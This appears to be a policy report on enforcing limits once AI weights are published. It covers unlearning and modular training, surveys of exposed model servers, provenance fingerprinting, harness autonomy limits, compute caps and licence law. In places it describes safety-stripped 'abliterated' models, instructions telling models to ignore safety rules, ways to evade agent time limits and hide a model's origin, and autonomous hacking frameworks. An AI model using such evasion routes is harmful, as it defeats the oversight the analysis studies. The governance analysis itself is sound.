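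Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does AI research, have tried to get round this with modular training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds extra units to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text concerns virology, for instance, the training program steers what the model learns into the virology units. The developer can later delete those units without changing the rest of the model. With four subjects, each kept or deleted, a single training run produces 16 different models.

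A developer could then offer the full model to vetted customers as a closed service and publish a version with the sensitive units deleted. The units would have to be deleted, not just turned off by a setting, because anyone with the published files could turn them back on.

*Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026), a news summary of the work, reports that deleting a module removed the knowledge as effectively as filtering and did not harm the model's general performance. The subjects included cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics. The cybersecurity result is encouraging because it suggests that some security knowledge can be separated from the rest. AE Studio reports in its newsletter that the removal held when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in, but it doesn't quantify their effort. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic listed modular training among methods that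 may be promising for making open models safer.

The largest model in these tests had 5 billion weights, and K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many. Nobody has yet published the weights of a leading model made this way. Like a filtered model, a model with a deleted module could probably still use the missing facts if someone supplied them in the prompt. A module also holds only what the training program steers into it, which is easier to do with a textbook on viruses than with an ability that the model picks up gradually from millions of ordinary programs.

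### A test on a leading model

Moonshot has run the closest thing to a full-scale test. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security holes. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training text and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish but kept the general programming work. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison.

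The comparison used recently disclosed security holes in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections turned on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, including Moonshot's figure for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

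| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering looks more effective when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Still, anyone who wants help with an exploit can now download a model that succeeds at about four in five of these tasks.

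Moonshot produced these figures in its own test, and outsiders have not checked them. However, a company that wanted to exaggerate its filter's success would be unlikely to publish them, and Moonshot deserves some credit for a comparison that few developers make public.

An obvious explanation is that hacking and programming overlap too much to separate. To find a security hole, a model has to follow what a program does with its memory and notice where the programmer's assumptions fail. Repairing software takes the same skill. Casper and colleagues had already listed as an open question whether filtering could limit offensive hacking when it is so closely tied to defence. The K3.1 Pro result suggests that filtering does not limit it much, but there are two reasons for caution.

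First, Moonshot filtered late. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which could already solve a third of these tasks. Filtering at that stage could slow further gains in the skill, but could hardly remove what K3 had learned in pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never saw the material. A developer that kept security text out of pretraining as well might do better, though its model would be somewhat less useful to programmers.

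Second, Moonshot may not have tried to reduce the model's hacking ability any further. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. By its own account it met that aim, because K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and it also scored below DeepSeek's open model. Moonshot argues that access to such a model also helps defenders, for example when they check old software that seldom gets a security review. That is a reasonable case for publishing a model that is good at hacking, but the 81% may therefore reflect what the company was content with more than what filtering can achieve.

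As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much fine-tuning would bring K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%. In November, FAR.AI tested the model's refusals but not the missing skill. The weights have been public for only a month, and retraining a model of this size is expensive. Retraining may also not be worth the effort for an attacker, who would regain only 9.5 points. The experiment would be more useful on a model whose developer had cut the skill to a low level, because the cost of restoring it would then be the public's main protection.

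### Who pays the cost

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this hard enough. Whether it is hard enough depends on the attacker. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* might well defeat someone with a grudge, a rented machine and no training in biology, who would have to find thousands of books' worth of the right text and fine-tune a model on it. A state laboratory could do that, but it employs biologists and so needs the model less. For biological weapons, then, the filter mostly hinders the people a model would help most, as a safeguard should.

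This protection is weaker than it looks, because only one person has to pay to undo it. Tse and colleagues point out that once someone has removed a model's safeguards, others can pass the modified model on, so a single modification can reach many users. Suppose that restoring a filtered subject costs $1 million. Almost none of a thousand people would each spend that, but if one of them does and posts the result, the other 999 get it for free. Someone who has spent that much may prefer to keep the result private, so the protection could last for some time, but the developer can't know when it has ended.

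These methods also can't enforce most of the limits that a plan to slow deployment would need. A developer can leave virology out of a model and still have a good product. But limits on letting a model work unsupervised for eight hours, or serve a customer whom a regulator has not approved, concern what the holder does with the model rather than any subject it has learned, so a developer can't impose them by leaving something out.

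Present evidence suggests that tamper resistance makes a published model harder to misuse but does not prevent misuse. It can make misuse much harder when the knowledge required is largely separate from the rest of what a model learns, such as the biology of pathogens, provided that nobody supplies the missing facts in the prompt. It has so far made little difference for skills that overlap with ordinary programming. In the one leading model for which a developer has published a comparison, most of the skill remained when the weights were released.

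## What private hosting and fine-tuning leave visible

Since safeguards inside the weights can't be relied on, a government might try to monitor how people use published models instead. It can enforce limits on use only if it finds out when somebody breaks them. People who argue that publication makes such limits unenforceable assume the government won't find out. They reason that a private copy leaves no trace because it sends nothing back to the developer.

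That assumption combines three questions: whether a model is running at all, which model it is, and who is running it. Someone chatting with an airline's assistant knows the airline is running a model but usually can't tell which one. A researcher who finds an unprotected server on the internet may see the name of a model but not know who owns the machine. A cloud company knows who rents its computers, but not necessarily what those customers are running.

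In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), concludes that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees learned about particular companies largely by asking them for documents and briefings. They sent requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

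Airbnb told US lawmakers that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use would not have appeared in the developers' sales figures. Both are well-known businesses that answer letters from Congress, whereas someone deliberately breaking a rule would be much less forthcoming.

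### Downloads and modified copies

Download counts are the easiest evidence to get. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that, among popular new models on Hugging Face, those from Chinese developers had 2.7 billion downloads (44.2% of the total) and those from American developers had 1.7 billion (27.9%). These figures are a reasonable guide to which developers are popular, but they measure use poorly. They miss copies that people pass on, and they include repeat downloads, such as the thirty a month that an automated test can add by fetching a fresh copy every night.

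Public sites also show some of what people do to the models. In a talk in late 2025, Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, invited the audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", and said that this would turn up some 7,000 models. An abliterated model is one whose weights somebody has altered so that it stops refusing requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss alone had hundreds of such versions within months of its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

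The search finds only models that someone has uploaded and labelled. It probably also counts some models more than once, since people often upload the same one in several compressed formats. Casper and colleagues add that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break the sites' content rules, so even the host of a modified model may not know what it does.

Fine-tuning happens on the user's own or rented machine, and nobody else is notified. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the latest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Neither sum would stand out on a company's cloud bill. Fine-tuning is therefore nearly invisible unless the person who did it shares the result.

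Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, which found that offenders prefer open models for generating such images. These models run offline on the offender's own device, where others are unlikely to detect the content.

### Servers left open to the internet

Some private hosting is visible by accident. By default, Ollama, a popular free program for running open models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But changing one setting, or installing it on a server in a common way, can open it to the whole internet without a password.

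In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these open servers every day for a year, up to February 2026. They tried Ollama's usual port on every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, and asked each server that replied which models it held. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, including 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and about 6% of the population turned over daily. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a separate survey with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts in 293 days. Nearly half advertised that their models could call tools, and at least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

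So outsiders can sometimes see that a model is running, and often a name for it, but the name comes from the server itself. *OllamaDrama (2026)*, a study that used a decoy server to attract attackers, points out that Ollama can also pass requests on to a model in somebody else's cloud. A cheap computer may therefore list a model that is too large for it to run.

Finding the owner is harder. Xu and colleagues found a registered name for only 43% of the addresses, and the name often belonged to a hosting company or an internet provider. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. The surveys also suggest different shares of servers in people's homes. SentinelLABS put about a third of its hosts on telecom and residential networks. Xu and colleagues put just under 10% of their addresses there, but they could not classify the majority that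 had no registered name, so the true share may be much higher.

Hosting companies could check their own networks for open Ollama servers and warn the customers concerned. Ten of these companies accounted for 46.69% of the observations in Xu and colleagues' survey. Warnings might not achieve much, though, because many owners seem to pay little attention to their servers. The team followed addresses whose software was too old to include fixes for five known security holes, and at most 2.9% of them upgraded.

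The surveys also miss many servers. Xu and colleagues list those behind firewalls, home routers or password checks, those on a port other than the one scanned, and those that use IPv6, the newer address system, which has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery (2026)* reports one confirmed exposed Ollama server among the devices it examined at the edges of networks, but warns against concluding that such exposure is rare. Other programs for running models, such as vLLM, need separate surveys.

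These counts are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many hidden servers there are for each exposed one. Staying hidden takes no skill, since Ollama's default settings already keep a server hidden. The surveys also found mostly small models, so an attacker who wanted a leading model would find few of them this way. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often takes up 271 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

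### Tracing a modified model to its parent

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model is a renamed derivative of a published one. Researchers have several ways to check, which differ mainly in what the tester must have.

A tester who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little. If a and b are the two lists of weights, one simple measure is their cosine similarity,

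(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories (2026)* tested two older methods based on weights and found that their scores dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models. Its own method compares how the computation unfolds inside the two models, and it scored close to 1 on every fine-tuned model in the test. An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its internal units, which leaves the answers unchanged but stops the two lists from lining up. Newer methods have to cope with that too.

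Casper and colleagues describe work that reconstructed whole family trees of models from their weights alone. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and comparing Casper's 7,000 uncensored models with one another would take about 24.5 million. Existing methods also mostly assume that each model has one parent, while many have several because people merge models by averaging their weights.

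A company that has renamed a model is unlikely to hand over its weights, so other tests use only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that compares a suspect model's outputs with those of its possible parent and checks whether the two are more alike than unrelated models would be. On more than 600 models, the test identified 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

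That second figure may not hold outside the experiment, because it depends on how common derivatives are. Suppose a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. If 500 of 1,000 products derive from the parent, the test flags 425 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 94% of the flagged products are derivatives. If only 20 of the 1,000 derive from it, the test flags 17 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the flagged products are unrelated. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to decide whom to question, but would need more evidence before accusing anyone.

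Products also change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example when a company adds its own standing instructions. *Stemma (2026)* explains that earlier tests relied on particular responses, which can shift with the prompt, the deployment or further training. It instead sorts the answers into a fixed set of choices and compares those. In the paper's experiments, this method separated related from unrelated models more consistently than the earlier tests did.

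A developer can also plant a watermark before publication. In one version, it trains the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, then later sends that prompt to any product it suspects of using the model. *KinGuard (2026)* tested several such marks after two passes of fine-tuning on ordinary public data. One had vanished and another had become unreliable, though the fine-tuning was not intended to remove them. KinGuard's own mark survived both the fine-tuning and merging with a model specialised in mathematics.

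| Method | What the tester needs | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The files of both models | Older methods weaken on some models, and newer ones do well in their inventors' tests |
| Comparing answers | The ability to question both models | Most derivatives remain detectable, at least among small models |
| Watermark | A mark planted before publication, and the ability to question the suspect | Some marks vanish after ordinary fine-tuning |

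Most of the evidence comes from small models. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion weights, and *AttnDiff (2026)*, another fingerprinting study, tested models with up to 14 billion, a two-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also seem to be doing little to prepare. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, although a developer might sensibly keep a watermark secret.

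Even a perfect test would identify only the model, not who holds the copy. Everyone who downloads a published model gets the same file, so a watermark in that file is the same for every holder. Testing a model also requires finding it and getting either its weights or its answers, which rules out testing one that a company uses only on internal documents.

### How hidden models come to light

The best-known case of an undisclosed base model was discovered without any of these methods. In March 2026, Cursor launched a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed the model's origin, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a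 quarter of the computing behind the final one. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing for further training as Moonshot used for the base model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

The extra training had changed the model a lot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, while its predecessor scored 44.2. People still learned which model Composer 2 was built on, because Cursor had left that model's name where users could find it and then chose to answer them. Composer 2 was also a public product used by programmers, who are more likely than most people to notice such things. A company that removed the name and refused to comment might have kept the secret for much longer.

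An attack can also reveal which model was used. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that they used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but this information came after the damage. DeepSeek also offers its models as a service, which the attackers may have used, so the case is weak evidence that investigators can trace a private copy.

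Moonshot knew more about Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 than Cursor's customers did. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open models for customers, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks therefore knew which model was running and for whom. Many users of the largest models need such a supplier because of the hardware these models require.

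### Which models need a supplier

A model runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes. An accelerator, the kind of chip that data centres use for AI, may have 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes ten of them.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each | What can hold it at 4 bits |
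|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | Many laptops |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A good personal computer |
| 1 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Four 141 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Ten 141 GB accelerators |

Ten accelerators are a bare minimum, because they leave only 10 gigabytes free and the model needs extra memory for every conversation in progress. Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so an operator would probably use two servers.

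People seem to choose models that fit their machines. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the models on the exposed hosts it studied were in 4-bit formats, and that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. Someone can run a model like that at home without buying anything unusual or needing a supplier. Unless they open the server to the internet or tell somebody, regulators and other outsiders have no practical way of knowing.

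The largest models mostly run on rented machines or in organisations that own suitable ones. However, a user could keep K3.1 Pro in a workstation's ordinary memory and wait a long time for each answer. That might be enough for one person with a few questions, but not for a business with thousands of customers.

An organisation that buys its own accelerators is visible to the seller, but the seller learns only what the buyer could run. The same chips can train a different model or simulate the weather, and the buyer can resell them. Electricity use wouldn't reveal a small installation. At about 700 watts each, ten accelerators draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A service with millions of users needs far more chips and power, so it is harder to hide, though a large data centre has many other possible uses.

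A supplier that rents out machines knows who pays the bill, unless the customer has given a false name or gone through a reseller. Throughout the rental, it can also see how many accelerators the customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Sixteen accelerators running day and night, with a steady flow of short requests and answers, look a lot like a large model serving users. To learn which model it is, the supplier would normally have to inspect the customer's files or memory, which a bank or hospital would expect it not to do.

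A company such as Fireworks that runs the model for a customer knows which model it is running, because it has to load it. It can also stop running the model. SentinelLABS notes that cloud providers have similar control over machines on their networks, whereas nobody has that control over a computer in a private home. So large-scale hosting is usually visible, but only to the supplier of the machines, and a government would have to get the information from that supplier. Whether the government can then punish anyone depends on the law. If the operator owns its machines, the supplier may not know how they are used after the sale.

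## Who sets the limits on an agent run from published weights

A supplier of computing power may know how much a customer uses, but it doesn't decide how freely the customer's agents act. The table splits that freedom into five parts, using the example of an online shop whose agent handles complaints and runs on an open-weight model.

| Part of autonomy | Cautious setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
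| Tools | Read emails and orders | Also send emails, browse the web and run programs |
| Permissions | Refund up to $50 | Refund any amount |
| Length of run | Stop after one complaint | Carry on until the inbox is empty |
| Number of copies | One | Five hundred at once |
| Human approval | A person confirms each refund | Nobody confirms anything |

The shop could switch from the cautious settings to the loose ones in an afternoon without changing the weights. All five are settings in the harness or in the accounts it logs in to, so whoever runs the model chooses them. Outsiders can still restrict some permissions. For example, the shop's bank can block transfers above $10,000, whether a clerk or an agent requests them. The model's developer can't impose a comparable limit once the shop has its own copy.

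Harnesses also matter to attackers. Anthropic expects that people's requests to a model will become a poorer guide to how dangerous they are than the harness they have built, because the harness lets the model link the stages of an attack without help.

A developer can put only tendencies in the weights, such as a tendency to request confirmation before deleting files. Further training can remove that tendency, as it can remove refusals, but an operator may not need to retrain the model. To request confirmation, the model outputs a line of text and stops. The harness can show that text to a person, or it can reply "yes" automatically and continue the run. The model cannot reliably distinguish between the two replies.

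Other limits can't be trained into a model. A model has no clock, so it can take account of how long it has been running only if the harness includes the time in its input. It also can't count the other copies of itself that are running.

### A one-hour limit

A law could require human approval for any agent to run for more than an hour. The developer of a closed model could apply this limit. If the developer runs the whole agent on its own servers, it can pause the agent after an hour until the customer approves.

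Enforcing the limits is harder when customers run their own harnesses and only send requests to the model. The developer then has to work out which requests belong to the same run, which it can often do because each request normally includes a record of the steps so far. A customer might evade the limits by having the agent summarise its work after 59 minutes and start a "new" run from the summary, or by writing a script that presses the approval button. The developer could look for both tricks, require a fingerprint instead of a click, and close the accounts of customers who persist. Some long runs would still get through, but the government would have only a handful of developers to deal with, each of which could refuse a customer's next request.

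When a company runs an agent from published weights, the model's developer has no control over the run. The company's managers can put a timer in the harness, and a regulator can order them to do so, ask for logs and question staff. If a host such as Fireworks AI runs the model for the company, the host could pause the company's requests, much as the developer of a closed model could. If the company uses its own machines, the regulator depends on the company's records. Those records may be good enough at a bank, which already keeps them for inspectors and has a lot to lose by breaking the rules. But the regulator would have thousands of companies to supervise, and would usually learn about a violation after it happened.

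When a private operator runs the agent, only that operator can apply the rule. The timer is a few lines in a program the operator can edit, and nobody else receives the requests sent to the model. Inspectors can't ask for the log of a run they don't know about.

The government could instead require people who publish harnesses to build in the timer. This might well help with careless users, who tend to keep the default settings. It would do much less to stop anyone who wanted longer runs, because harnesses are as easy to copy as weights. ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences by attacking it, came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies soon began using it. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the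 internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the tool had left GitHub. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, so the count measures the tool's spread, not the number of attackers.

Even perfect compliance with the one-hour rule wouldn't stop most attackers, because it requires only a person's approval, which an attacker can give. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which someone chose the target and told an agent to find a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The rule would have required the attacker to approve the run once.

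Approval becomes a burden only when one person runs many agents. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group used ARTEX in an attack where its agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. If a group ran a separate agent against each of 2,250 targets and obeyed the one-hour limit, somebody would have to approve a run every 1.6 seconds. The limit could therefore restrain an honest company that runs many agents, and it might catch an agent that has gone wrong, but it is a poor defence against people who want the agent to do harm.

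### What the autumn 2026 warnings attribute to open models

Attackers already use agents in this way, though it is less clear how often those agents run on open weights. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In a passage that Johnson quotes, it attributes the rise to attack frameworks (harnesses built for hacking) "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

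An API lets a program send requests to a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells that access without permission. The resold models are presumably mostly closed ones, since anyone can get an open model legally. The developer of a closed model can shut a reseller's accounts, but it can't cut off an attacker who runs an open model on a private server. The officials gave no figures for how many attackers used each route. If most of the autumn's attacks relied on resold access, better checks by a few companies could have prevented many of them, at least until the attackers switched to open models.

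The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, provides even less evidence about open weights, because it doesn't identify the models that the attackers' frameworks used to make decisions. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs agencies to use the term.) The bureau warns of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Its technical details concern the frameworks, and include advice on recognising ARTEX from its name in network traffic or from accounts created within seconds.

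Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks. The Hacker News points out that CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers get good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's when they have a sophisticated harness, according to Johnson. The safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker whose request fails can start a new session. This is decent evidence that open models are good enough for real attacks. As with the attacks on South Korean banks, though, the models may have run on DeepSeek's own service.

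A controlled test avoids the problem of working out which model an attacker used. The research group Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It worked without human help, starting from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Each fix shows where the vulnerability is, so an agent that reads it quickly can attack people who are still waiting for the update.

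Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the British officials' view that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. The FBI recommends that organisations cut off stolen credentials automatically and give their own software short-lived passwords with narrow permissions. An organisation can impose limits like these on any agent that reaches its network, whoever runs the agent and whichever model it uses.

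### Computing power as a cap on the number of agents

Published weights are free, but an operator still has to pay for the computing power to run them. This is the main reason to doubt that publication removes every limit on an agent's autonomy. The operator can remove a timer or an approval step by editing a file, but can't add computing power that way.

Ord (2025) develops this argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Developers had begun to get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task, in addition to training it more. The computing power used to run a trained model is called inference compute. An operator with an amount C of inference compute can complete C/c tasks if each task needs c. If c rises by a factor of 100, the same machines can complete only 1% as many tasks.

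Someone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If inference becomes the larger expense, free weights are worth less to honest users and attackers alike. Ord concludes that this would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote without that qualifier that the change would lower the importance of open-weight models.

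Ord's scenario assumes that trained ability stays near the level of GPT-5 or rises slowly, while most gains come from longer computation. Open models have not followed that pattern very closely. Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's much greater hacking ability to its training data, and everyone who downloads the weights gets that improvement.

The limit on the number of agents worldwide is also very high. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build. They found that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of the time. It could support billions of agents using cheaper models, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion. Delays in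 building data centres could mean that these numbers are reached later.

A private group would need only a tiny share of that capacity. If the world can run 100 million agents, an operator with one hundred-thousandth of the capacity can run 1,000. If agents need less computing power and the world can run 2 billion, the same share runs 20,000. Either number would probably be enough for a criminal gang. A company that wanted to replace the workforce of a whole industry would need far more, and would have trouble hiding it. The cap therefore does more to slow the economic effects of agents than to prevent attacks.

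Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government could therefore, in principle, demand information about most of it. But Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers don't use much of the world's computing power, so rules that cover only those developers would leave a lot of capacity for others to rent.

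### Falling prices

The usual objection to a cap on computing power is that it won't limit agents for long, because each task needs less computing power over time. Capacity to run agents grows both with the number of chips and with how efficiently they are used. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

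Better models add to this, since a smaller model can often do what once required a large one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If longer computation makes a task 100 times as expensive, as in Ord's example, the price would return to its original level in a little over two years at the slower rate and in about eight months at the faster rate. A browser attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $110 after one year at the slower rate.

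These figures are for a fixed level of ability, however. A thousand agents as good as today's best will get cheaper with time, but the best agents available at any given time will remain expensive. Defenders also get cheaper agents. Falling prices are a strong reason not to rely on computing power as a permanent limit, but the need for it could still delay uses that require very large numbers of agents by a year or two.

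Ord admits that the argument fails for misuse that needs only a few tasks, such as getting the information to make a biological or chemical weapon. A user can apply a thousand times the usual computation to one hard problem without a data centre. Longer computation may even increase the danger, because it makes more models capable of such a task.

An operator can also run many agents across separate sites. Ord points out that training benefits from having the machines together, while inference can run in many locations, which makes customer checks and data-centre monitoring less effective. An operator who rented capacity for a thousand agents from one company might attract attention, but if the operator rented enough for fifty agents from each of twenty companies, each company would see only a small customer.

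## Which licences and laws can still be enforced

An operator who spreads agents across twenty hosting companies may be breaking a licence or a law, but the rule only limits the operator if somebody can enforce it. Speed limits can be enforced because a camera detects the speeding car, the number plate identifies the owner, a court can fine the owner, and the police can take a repeat offender off the road. If the car has foreign plates, the camera still detects it, but the fine may go unpaid.

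Enforcing a limit on the use of an AI model requires somebody to detect the breach, trace it to a person or organisation, be able to punish them, and be able to stop the use. The first three together deter people. If each succeeds half the time, an offender has a one-in-eight chance of punishment, so a fine of €1 million deters only people who expect to gain less than €125,000. The power to stop the use matters most when the harm is continuing or the offender doesn't care about fines.

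### Licence terms and the Llama case

Weights usually come with a licence, which permits people to use the model on certain conditions. Some licences allow almost any use, while others include acceptable-use terms, which list what users may not do. Meta's terms for Llama 2, for example, prohibited military uses and espionage.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military model called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-weight version of Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese armed forces was unauthorised. One of its research executives doubted that so little data could have achieved much, so the case is better evidence that a licence can fail to prevent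 military use than that this use was dangerous.

Meta could discover this breach without searching private servers because the researchers had described their work in a paper that June, with their names and institutions on it. Meta could then declare that they had lost their licence, but a Chinese court was unlikely to enforce an American company's ban on helping the Chinese army, and Meta couldn't stop the researchers from using a copy they already had. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as a sign that such terms are often hard to enforce, and conclude that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about what the licence allows.

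Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta could have sued the contractors in an American court for using the model without permission, so the licence terms were a real constraint on them, though they barely constrained a Chinese military institute.

As a contract, a licence binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the files from a torrent may never have done so. Copyright would bind everyone, but it is unclear whether it protects weights, since a training program produces them rather than a human author. A developer can sometimes get material taken down without a court ruling on who owns it. GitHub, for example, removed 403 repositories after Meta's complaint in 2023.

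### Asking a developer to recall a model

Some laws rely on the developer to act after release. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though commentators sometimes describe this as a power to order a recall. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a danger on a European scale.

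Under Article 101 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that offer models there, according to Article 2 in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a copy of the full law.

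Suppose the Commission asks Mistral to recall Large 4. The Commission could easily detect the model and trace it to Mistral, which published it under its own name. It could also punish Mistral, because Mistral is a French company with European customers. But Mistral couldn't take back the copies that other people hold. If the developer were Chinese and had no office or customers in Europe, the Commission might not be able to collect a fine either.

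The Act may not require a recall to succeed. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its disabling or its removal from service. Under that wording, an honest attempt would probably count. However, the definition covers AI systems, which are finished products, while Article 93 concerns models, and the Act doesn't define the recall of a model. It would also be hard to call a provider negligent for failing to do something impossible.

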